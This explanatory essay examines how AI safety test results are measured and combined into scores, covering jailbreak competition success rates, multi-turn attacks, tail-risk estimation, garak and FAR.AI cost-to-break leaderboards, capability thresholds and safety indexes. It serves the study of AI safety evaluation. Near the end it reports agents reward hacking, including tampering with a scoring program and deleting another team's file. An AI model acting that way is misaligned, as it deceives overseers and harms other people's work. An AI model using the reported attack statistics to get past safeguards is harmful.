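A low attack success rate per attempt can still mean frequent failures if people keep trying. Gray Swan held a public competition from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. They made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt on GPT-6.1 Terra had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in about 230 attempts.

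Real attempts are not independent, though. Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. At a steady 2.8% per attempt, a participant would have a 26% chance of at least one success after about 11 messages, but participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. Either most participants must have stopped early or some must have been far more skilled than others, and probably both. The 2.8% is also an average over people, so it understates the threat from a skilled and persistent attacker.

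In an earlier competition, participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents and caused more than 60,000 policy violations, a rate of about 3%, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The organizers then used the data to build a benchmark whose attacks succeed almost 100% of the time against every agent tested. The 3% average understates the risk from an attacker who can skip the attacks that failed for other people.

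Success rates do not always rise with repeated attempts as fast as they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which hidden instructions got past that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100, so some cases are evidently much harder to break than others.

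An attacker can adapt to each reply in a conversation. Conley and Chang compared such multi-turn attacks with single prompts, and the table gives the success rates for four of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate. Extra turns alone are unlikely to explain why Nova 2 Lite's rate was lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, since an attacker with several turns can always start with a single prompt. The two tests probably differ in their material as well. Conley and Chang also chose many prompts because they were hard to resist, and they caution against reading the results as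 rates of real-world harm. Even so, the models' rankings differ so much between the two tests that a single-turn rate is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand a persistent attacker.

Models can also fail when someone repeats a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any attack, to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 replies per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, a difference that the single-reply rates did not show.

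The 74% may be too high because the AI judge's false positives also add up over 10,000 replies. If the judge had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each safe reply, independently of the others, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests.

Generating 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the change:

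$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $m$ replies from the unsafe version, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful. The fraction gives little weight to harmful replies that the original model would almost never write. The method matched the long calculation using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most proprietary models.

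*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts rare failures by extrapolating from smaller tests. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behavior, tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as queries are added, and extends the trend. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell a developer that a problem is probably coming. But the forecasts use only the ten highest probabilities, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

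In a widely used service, rare failures matter even without a determined attacker. Suppose a service gets a billion messages a day and one in a million asks for help with a mass-casualty weapon. A model that complies with 0.1% of those requests would help about once a day, yet a test with 1,000 weapons attacks could easily produce no successes.

### Expected loss and the worst cases

Risk analysts often define risk as the expected loss, which also served as a basis for weights earlier:

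$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i\, x_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of event $i$ and $x_i$ is the damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers commonly express the damage in money, so that the expected loss might come out in euros per year.

Kaplan and Garrick consider it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this treats an unlikely disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. They define risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. Sorting the list by damage gives a curve that shows how likely a loss of at least any given size is. The expected loss is only the mean of that curve, and they argue that one number is "not a big enough concept" to convey the whole risk.

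Finance has a measure for the bad end of the curve. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. With $n$ test results sorted from worst to best and $m$ equal to 5% of $n$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{95} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{(i)}$$

where $L_{(1)}$ is the largest loss. The older value at risk (VaR) gives only the loss at the edge of the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, call CVaR the more consistent measure, and note that a portfolio with a low CVaR must also have a low VaR.

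The next table applies these measures to Models A and B, again with a loss of 1,000 for each successful weapons attack and 1 for any other successful attack. It also includes two hypothetical models, each tested with 1,000 attacks. Model C fails once, on a weapons request, and Model D fails every time, but only on mild requests.

| Model | Attack success rate | Expected loss per attack | VaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% |
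|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0% | 10.08 | 1 | 200.8 |
| B | 15.3% | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Models C and D have the same expected loss, although C nearly always refuses and D never does. CVaR is higher for C, which reflects the great damage C can do. VaR wrongly ranks C as safer than D, because C's single failure lies well inside the worst 5% of outcomes and the loss at the edge of that 5% is zero.

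Whether C is worse than D is debatable. If the weight of 1,000 already reflects how bad a successful attack in the weapons category is, one such success is by definition as bad as 1,000 mild ones, and preferring D counts the severity twice. The usual reason to prefer D anyway is that society can correct or compensate for many small harms but may not recover from a very large one. This reason is strongest when the worst outcome is irreversible.

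CVaR has technical weaknesses too. It ignores everything outside the worst cases, so Models B and D get the same value although D fails more than six times as often. It also depends on the mix of test items. If the testers added 1,000 easy attacks that all failed, Model A's CVaR would drop from 200.8 to 100.8 even though the model hadn't changed. And it includes only failures that the test found. Model B's CVaR of 1, like its attack success rate, is based on a test in which all 20 weapons attacks failed.

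*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. *SHARP* reports that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails, but its main results don't show this. The models rank in the same order by average and by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Their averages were 0.46 and 0.45, and their CVaR values were 3.50 and 3.78. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a CVaR less than half that of most other models, and its average was also by far the lowest.

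For these prompts, the average was a good guide to the tail, which is evidence against assuming that every average hides severe failures. But the worst answer to a prompt about social bias is still only a very biased answer, so the study had nothing comparable to a successful attack for weapons information counted among successful attacks for explicit stories. The worst 5% also consisted of only about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues treat their harm scores as reliable for ranking but not as calibrated measurements of how much harm was done, which an average over the worst cases requires.

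A critic of a nuclear safety study objected that any list of accidents is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" for accidents nobody had thought to list, and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the absence of any such accident so far. Safety scores have no such category, so an unlisted harm gets a weight of zero.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types seen exactly once in testing to bound the chance that the next session will reveal a new type. In the classical version of this method, if 30 types have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, about 1% of future sessions will show a new type. This estimates how often new failures will appear, but not whether any of them will be catastrophic.

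### From a harmful reply to a catastrophe

Skeptics can object that a successful attack on a chatbot does not by itself cause a catastrophe. Someone who gets a harmful reply about a weapon must still obtain materials, make the weapon work and use it without getting caught. The reply may also be wrong or useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable before it counts, whereas harassment can do harm as soon as the model writes it. Skeptics can therefore argue that the weight of 1,000 compares harm that mild failures actually cause with harm that grave failures are only imagined to cause.

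A recent case supports the objection. A researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, found that some outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information that gave no meaningful help toward real harm. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a test could easily have counted such replies as successful attacks.

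The objection is a good reason to give weapons successes less weight, though perhaps not by enough to change the ranking. If only one of Model A's ten weapons successes gave real help, A's total would fall from 10,080 to 1,080, still about seven times B's. Even then, A would score better than B only if that one useful reply counted less than 73 times as much as a mild success.

Whether a useful reply should count as more than 73 times as bad as an explicit story depends on the chance that the reply leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose such an attack would kill 1,000 people. If the chance is one in 100,000, each useful reply causes an expected 0.01 deaths, and most people would consider that far more than 73 times as bad as an explicit story. If the chance is one in a billion, a million useful replies cause one expected death, and the answer is much less clear.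 Nobody has measured this chance, so a score that includes it would be uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Testers may be unable to tell how much harm a successful weapons attack would lead to, but that doesn't make the pooled rate a better measure of danger, because it still counts ten possible contributions to a mass killing the same as ten explicit stories. The objection is also weaker for AI agents, because an agent that deletes records or sends private files to a criminal has already done the damage.

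Analysts have begun to estimate the missing steps. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends combining numbers with the judgment of national security experts to turn capability test results into risk estimates. The numbers help show how uncertain the overall estimate is and which assumptions the experts disagree about. The report covers only one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Anthrax and state weapons programs would need separate analyses, so a weight for the whole weapons category would require many estimates.

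## Scoring rules that limit trade-offs between categories

The formula behind a composite score determines how far a good result in one harm category can offset a bad one in another. The arithmetic mean allows a lot of offsetting, and the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum allow progressively less. A test with a separate pass mark for every category allows none, and a table of results with no total leaves readers to weigh the categories themselves. The stricter rules make it harder to hide a failure like Model A's on weapons, but they either ignore much of the test data or require someone to decide how much failure is acceptable.

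### From the mean to the minimum

These rules usually use each category's safe rate, which is the share of attacks that the model resisted, or $x_k = 1 - r_k$. In the two-model example, Model A has safe rates of 90%, 92%, 94% and 95% in four categories and 50% on weapons. Model B has 80%, 85%, 90% and 90% in those four categories and 100% on weapons.

The four rules belong to one family, the power means:

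$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k x_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Lowering $p$ gives the worst category more influence on the score. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the $K$th root of the product of the safe rates. As $p$ falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest safe rate.

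| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model A with its other four attack success rates cut to 1% | Weapons success rate at which an otherwise perfect model ties with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.892 | 55% |
| Geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.864 | 45% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.828 | 39% |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 20% |

Model B scores higher than Model A under all four rules, and its lead grows from about five points to 30. If Model A's developer improved every category except weapons, A could narrowly overtake B under the arithmetic mean, where B's unrounded score is 0.890. A couldn't overtake B under the geometric mean, because even perfect scores in the other four categories would raise A only to 0.871. But the geometric and harmonic means still let strong categories make up for a good deal of weakness in another. As the last column shows, a model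 could fail against more than a third of weapons attacks and still tie with B under either mean if it resisted all other attacks.

The Human Development Index is a precedent for changing the mean. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the index's arithmetic mean of health, education and income scores with a geometric mean, so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health.

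The change has less effect on safety scores, because the safe rates of well-defended models are all close to 100%. Suppose a model fails on 5% of weapons attacks and no others. Its arithmetic mean is 0.9900, its geometric mean 0.9898 and its harmonic mean 0.9896. Under the geometric mean, one point of safe rate in category $i$ offsets $x_j/x_i$ points in category $j$. Model A has safe rates of 50% on weapons and 95% on agent misbehavior, so a point on weapons offsets 1.9 points on agent misbehavior. For the model with the 5% failure rate, a point on weapons offsets only 1.05 points elsewhere. These means therefore penalize a 50% failure rate in a category but barely penalize a 5% failure rate, which may already be intolerable for weapons.

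A different mean still requires weights. If the categories keep the weights that pooling gives them, with 2% for weapons, the weighted geometric mean is 0.91 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B, so Model A is ahead again. The use of safe rates also matters, because a geometric mean of attack success rates would give Model B a perfect score of zero for having no successful weapons attacks, no matter how badly it did in other categories.

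HiveTrace uses both harmonic and geometric means in its leaderboard of filters that separate harmful from harmless text. A filter's score on each dataset is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful texts it catches and the share of harmless texts it lets through. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean of these scores within each group of datasets, such as jailbreak tests, and the geometric mean of the group scores.

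A harmonic mean pulls a group's score toward its weakest dataset, but HiveTrace overstates this effect when it says that the weakest dataset defines the score. Four datasets at 0.95 and one at 0.50 would give a group score of 0.81. HiveTrace also says that the geometric mean across groups penalizes imbalance more strongly, which is true compared with an arithmetic mean, but a harmonic mean would penalize it even more. HiveTrace publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and warns that small differences in rank may be due to chance.

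### What the minimum ignores

With the minimum, good results in other categories can't offset the worst one, so a developer can raise the score only by improving the worst category. The main drawback is that the score misses improvements everywhere else. When Model A's developer cuts four attack success rates to 1%, users get a much better product, but the minimum stays at 0.50.

The minimum also treats a 20% failure rate as equally bad in every category, regardless of how severe the harm is. Model B's score of 0.80 comes from adult sexual content. If B began to comply with four of the 20 weapons attacks, its safe rate on weapons would fall to 0.80, but its overall score would stay the same.

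Chance affects the minimum more than it affects a mean, and always makes the model look worse. If a model has a true attack success rate of 5% in each of 11 categories and is tested with 24 requests per category, as in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, its worst category will show a rate of about 13% on average. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, the worst would average only about 6%. A publisher that added categories or used fewer prompts in each would therefore make every model look worse, and the category that set the score would often change from one run to the next.

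Blocking compensation between categories doesn't always favor the safer model, either. A publisher could count the categories in which each model does better. Model A would then win by four categories to one, because its 50-point deficit on weapons would count no more than a one-point deficit.

### Garak's two tiers

Garak, an open-source program that runs automated attacks on language models, uses a mixture of minimums, harmonic means and weights. Its unit is a pair made up of a probe, which is a set of attacks of one kind, and a detector, which checks the replies for one kind of failure. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how the program turns the results into a number from 1.0 to 5.0, where higher is better:

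1. It grades each pair's pass rate from 1 (awful) to 5 (great). It does the same for the pair's Z-score, which measures how the system compares with other models.
2. It keeps the lower of the two grades.
3. It sorts the pairs into tiers by importance and drops everything below the second tier.
4. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two remaining tiers.
5. It averages the two tiers, with twice as much weight on tier 1, and rounds to one decimal place.

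Keeping the lower grade means a system can't make up for a poor pass rate by being better than its rivals. It also can't get a good grade for an adequate pass rate if other models do far better.

Suppose a system has tier-1 grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and tier-2 grades of 5, 4 and 4. The harmonic means are

$$\text{tier 1: } \frac{4}{\frac15+\frac15+\frac15+\frac11} = 2.5 \qquad \text{tier 2: } \frac{3}{\frac15+\frac14+\frac14} \approx 4.29$$

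and the final score is

$$\frac{2 \times 2.5 + 1 \times 4.29}{3} \approx 3.1$$

With arithmetic means the system would have scored 4.1, so the harmonic mean lowers the score by a full point because of the single failing grade. This matches one of garak's stated aims, giving lower scores to models whose performance varies more.

The size of that penalty depends on the number of probes. If tier 1 held 40 pairs, one graded 1 and 39 graded 5, its harmonic mean would be 4.5. With a perfect second tier, the system would score 4.7 despite completely failing an important probe.

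The 2:1 weighting applies to whole tiers, not to individual pairs, so if tier 1 had more than twice as many pairs as tier 2, each tier-2 pair would count more than each tier-1 pair. Results in lower tiers have no weight.

The grades are also ordinal, so the harmonic mean depends on how garak numbers them. With grades numbered 1 to 5, a steadier system that gets 3, 3, 3 and 3 beats the system with the tier-1 grades above by 3 to 2.5. If the same five grades were numbered 2 to 6, the systems would tie at 4. If they were numbered 3 to 7, the steadier system would lose, 5 to 5.25. Garak's documentation requires only a number, "though not necessarily in a metric space", which means that distances between scores may have no meaning.

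The documentation recommends the score only to people who absolutely must have a single number. It calls relying on the score instead of the full results a security risk without exceptions, and warns, "Do not do this, do not let other people do this." Scores are comparable only between runs with the same version and settings, and the program prints a checksum to help users confirm that these match. A newer version will most likely give the same system a worse score.

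### A floor for every category

A floor is the lowest safe rate that a model may have in a category. If category $k$ has a floor $f_k$, the model passes only if

$$x_k \ge f_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Unlike the minimum, floors can reflect severity, because each category can have its own floor. If a publisher requires 75% on sexual content and violence, 90% on data leakage and agent misbehavior, and 99% on weapons, Model B passes and Model A fails. China's national standard also has a pass mark, but it applies to all 31 types of risk together, so it does not limit trade-offs between them.

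Floors discard a lot of information. A model with a 98.9% safe rate on weapons fails and one with 99.1% passes, although their rates are nearly the same. Developers gain nothing by exceeding a floor. If the publisher raised the floor for data leakage from 90% to 91%, both models in the example would fail, and the result would no longer help anyone choose between them.

A publisher can recover some of that information by setting a floor for the gravest category, then ranking the models that pass by their mean safe rate in the others. Model A would drop out even though its mean across those other four categories is 93%, compared with 86% for Model B. This rule is sensible for a publisher that won't let better results elsewhere offset weapons failures, and it still rewards progress on common harms.

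Checking whether a model meets a floor also requires enough attacks. With 20 attacks, a model can show a 99% safe rate only by resisting all of them. A model with a true failure rate of 5%, five times the permitted level, would resist all 20 in 36% of runs. Requiring a model to resist all of 299 attacks is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail that test 78% of the time. Wrongful failures also accumulate across categories. If an acceptable model had a 95% chance of clearing each of 12 independent floors, it would clear all of them only 54% of the time.

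The hardest part of setting a floor is justifying its level. One way is to start from how much harm seems tolerable. The imaginary service described earlier receives a thousand requests a day for help with mass-casualty weapons, or 365,000 a year. If its owner would accept at most one helpful answer a year, the failure rate could be no higher than about 0.0003%. Demonstrating that with a fixed list of attacks would take more than a million attempts without a single success. It can therefore be impossible to directly test a floor based on consequences, and the floors that testers can check may be too low for the harm in question.

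### The price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI bases its floor on what other developers already do. It published the floor on July 29, 2026, with a leaderboard that measures resistance to attack in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke known attacks down into building blocks, had software recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

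Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI estimates that finding such an attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. All four developers have since released newer models.

The price of breaking a model gives unlike domains a common unit, but these prices shouldn't be averaged. If a model cost $24 to break in one domain and $14,000 in another, the average would be about $7,000, which no attacker would need to pay. An attacker who would settle for either kind of help would pay $24. The best argument for using the minimum is that attackers look for the weakest point, whereas averages suit harms that arise by chance.

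The argument is limited because someone who wants a biological weapon gains nothing from cheap help with hacking. It applies better to the same kind of harm across different models. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so, as FAR.AI points out, the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest models available. A regulator might therefore learn more from the lowest price at which any available model provides help with biological weapons than from one model's average across domains.

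The price measures how hard an attack is to find, not how much damage the resulting help would do. The three-quarters rule also excludes an attack that works on 70% of biological requests, although that would satisfy many attackers. The figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, but for some models, real expertise increased the number of reliable attacks tenfold. Since $14,000 is only a lower bound for the two strongest models, it can't show which of them is harder to break.

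The floor, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI built it entirely from defenses that other developers already use in their products. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a model is secure, but failing it shows that attackers can break the model with techniques that competitors already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in procurement or use it to decide which models and domains need more testing.

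Basing a floor on existing defenses is a good answer to developers who call it unrealistic, because a competitor has already reached it. But the floor may still be too low. If every developer had weak defenses against some attack, the standard would leave that attack out.

A floor tied to current practice also moves as that practice changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar choice for risk thresholds, between a fixed baseline and one that moves with the industry. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids that, but it may allow "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to a risk that keeps growing. The Forum regards the choice as unresolved.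 FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as attacks and defenses evolve, which would guard against creep only as long as the best developers keep improving.

### Capability thresholds as gates

AI developers' own policies for severe risks mostly work like floors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 developers' policies as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a particular domain that call for stronger protection. Nine also state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

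Unlike an attack success rate, a capability threshold measures what a model could help a person do if it complied. Microsoft's policy, for example, rates a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability as low if the model provides only public information. The rating is critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill to develop and deliver a known weapon.

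Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself rule out a release. In simplified form, the developer may release the model only if

$$c_k < \tau_k \quad \text{or the safeguards for } k \text{ are sufficient, for every } k$$

where $c_k$ is the model's capability in domain $k$ and $\tau_k$ is the threshold. Attack success rates help with the second condition, because they are evidence of whether the safeguards work. A model that is weak at hacking gets no extra allowance for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows this domain-by-domain pattern, with separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities, Critical cybersecurity capabilities and High self-improvement capabilities.

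Checking capability first also deals with part of the severity problem, because a successful attack matters less if the model can't provide any information beyond what is available in a library.

However, most of these gates have no numerical thresholds. Under its policy, OpenAI holds back a model with High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young. According to METR, xAI and Magic are the exceptions and rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

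The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that such policies often don't explain why the developer chose a threshold or how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. Without these explanations, an outsider can't tell whether a 3% attack success rate on biological requests is enough protection. Two developers could report the same rate and reach opposite decisions without breaking their own rules.

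The gates also cover few harms, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's policy is broader and includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, but most of the 12 have no threshold for ordinary data leakage or explicit stories. Adding these everyday harms would require dozens of new thresholds, each with its own justification, and that effort is harder to defend for minor harms such as profanity than for severe ones such as nerve agents.

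### Seventeen benchmarks and no total

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker gives separate results and leaves readers to combine them, with no overall score or ranking on its main page. It launched on December 1, 2026, the same day as the combined index from Artificial Analysis. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and nine risk areas. Four areas are catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five are general (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias).

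Sometimes a profile is enough to rank two models without weights. GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower failure rate than Gemini 4 Neon in the tests for chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking (cheating on a task instead of doing it properly). For reward hacking, the rates are 0.8% for Astra and 8.0% for Neon. Any average with positive weights would put Astra ahead on these tests, and so would the minimum.

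As the number of benchmarks grows, it becomes rarer for one model to beat another on all of them. If results on different benchmarks were unrelated, the chance that one of two models would win on every benchmark would be one in 16 for five benchmarks and one in 65,536 for 17. Real results are related, so the chance is higher, but the order of the models does change from one benchmark to another. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest reward-hacking rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. A company whose agent answers email from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from one whose agent writes code on a closed network.

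A total would also be hard to calculate because Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averages over different sets of tests aren't comparable, and averaging only the tests all the models share would discard half of Astra's results.

A profile still averages results within each category. The reward-hacking rate, for example, is a mean over 25 scenarios, which according to Faisal include both tampering with a scoring program and harming other people's work. In one case, an agent assigned to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The mean doesn't show which of these behaviors a model tends toward. The individual results are also noisy. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar scores may be due to chance.

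The main drawback of a profile is the work it leaves to the reader. Someone who knows what a product will do can ignore irrelevant benchmarks, set a minimum standard for the most dangerous ones and compare the rest. A reader without that knowledge or time will probably simplify the results in some other way. Faisal's own article simplifies them by focusing its headline and most of its comparisons on reward hacking, one benchmark out of 17. It covers the chemical and biological results in half a sentence.

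## Whether to publish a single number

Supporters of publishing one number argue that buyers and officials face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a model or permit its release, and don't have time to read dozens of attack success rates. They also argue that if experts don't combine the rates, other people will do it badly. AILuminate's top-level grade serves these buyers and officials, and Ghosh and colleagues say it provides "actionable insights to non-experts".

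### Decisions and readers

The first claim is true, but a yes-or-no decision about one use needs only a criterion for that use. Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its internal email and will accept an attack success rate of at most 8% on data leakage. Model A from the two-model example passes with 6%, and Model B fails with 10%. Now suppose an official deciding whether the public may use a model sets a limit of 1% on help with mass-casualty weapons. Model A fails with 50%. None of the 20 attacks on Model B succeeded, but 20 are too few to confirm that it meets the limit. Neither decision requires a composite score, and no single ranking could be right for both. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar reason for publishing hazard grades, which is that deployments can face different hazards.

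A general-purpose model has no single use, so an official has to consider every harm at once. The official can use a separate minimum standard for each category to decide whether such a model is acceptable, but not to decide which of two acceptable models is better. Anyone choosing between them must weigh the categories against each other, and a composite score with published weights at least makes that trade-off explicit.

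The second claim is also mostly true. Gray Swan's tracker has 78 model reports, and few buyers will read them all. But most buyers need only some of the results. The company with the email agent could start with those for data leakage, prohibited actions and resistance to instructions hidden in messages. A single figure can also be limited to one purpose. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by an attacker's costs, but only for chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

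### Four composite scores inside another

Good evidence supports the third claim, that other people will combine the results badly, but experts make mistakes too. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the mean of the six domain averages.

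Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition of the index with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The index lists OpenAI's grade as C in the tables but C+ in the text.

The domain for current harms includes four other composite scores: HELM Safety, Zeng and colleagues' AIR-Bench, TrustLLM (which covers areas such as truthfulness and privacy), and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety. The table shows six of the eight models that have results.

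| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | **0.62** | **34.8** |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | **0.94** | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | **0.98** | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Three different models rank first on at least one of the four scores, but Mistral Large ranks last on all four. A buyer who saw only one score could easily misjudge how strongly the evidence supports the top-ranked model.

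Some of the averages are also doubtful. Gemini's 0.87 on HELM Safety is the mean of four tests instead of five. Its score on the fifth, BBQ, was 0.00, and including it would lower the mean to 0.70, the second-worst result. A score of exactly zero on multiple-choice questions suggests a technical fault, so there may be a good reason to leave it out. Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is harder to explain, because no weighting of the four domain scores listed below it (0.81 to 0.85) could produce an average that low. Qwen's average on the Center for AI Safety dashboard excludes the test of attacks on agents, for which Qwen has no result. Readers can spot these problems only because the index prints the component scores along with the averages.

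Journalists simplified the index further. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) begins by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts. But those experts gave it only a C+, and the Future of Life Institute says that even the strongest companies are far from meeting adequate expectations. An AFP story in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), put the industry's poor results in its headline. Publishing an expert total therefore doesn't prevent careless summaries, but unlike a ranking, a grade on an absolute scale can show the public that every company did poorly.

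### Value judgments behind the number

A composite score can hide the judgments that went into it. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside the panel can tell what weights the reviewers used. If every reviewer had weighted the indicators equally, HELM Safety would account for about 1.9% of a company's overall score. Endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe would account for about 1.7%. Many readers would be surprised that the two would count almost equally.

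Reviewers' discretion can also lead to uneven treatment. The 2026 edition added an indicator for military use of AI. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but that reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. It acknowledges that letting experts use their judgment can conflict with treating companies consistently.

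This objection applies mainly to undisclosed weights. Value judgments are easier to see in a formula with fixed, published weights than in the impression a reader forms by glancing at 17 results. Readers can also ask the formula's author to defend each weight.

### Improving the score cheaply

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Yu and colleagues warn that the fixed metrics in safety benchmarks encourage gaming. A composite score makes this problem worse by rewarding developers for working on whichever category is easiest to improve.

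Suppose Model A's developer needs one week to cut the success rate on sexual content by a percentage point, and five weeks to do the same for weapons. A week on sexual content lowers the pooled rate by 0.4 points, while a week on weapons lowers it by 0.004 points. With the category average, a week on sexual content still lowers the result five times as much as a week on weapons. To lower the combined rate fastest, the developer would start with weapons only if weapons had more than five times the weight of sexual content.

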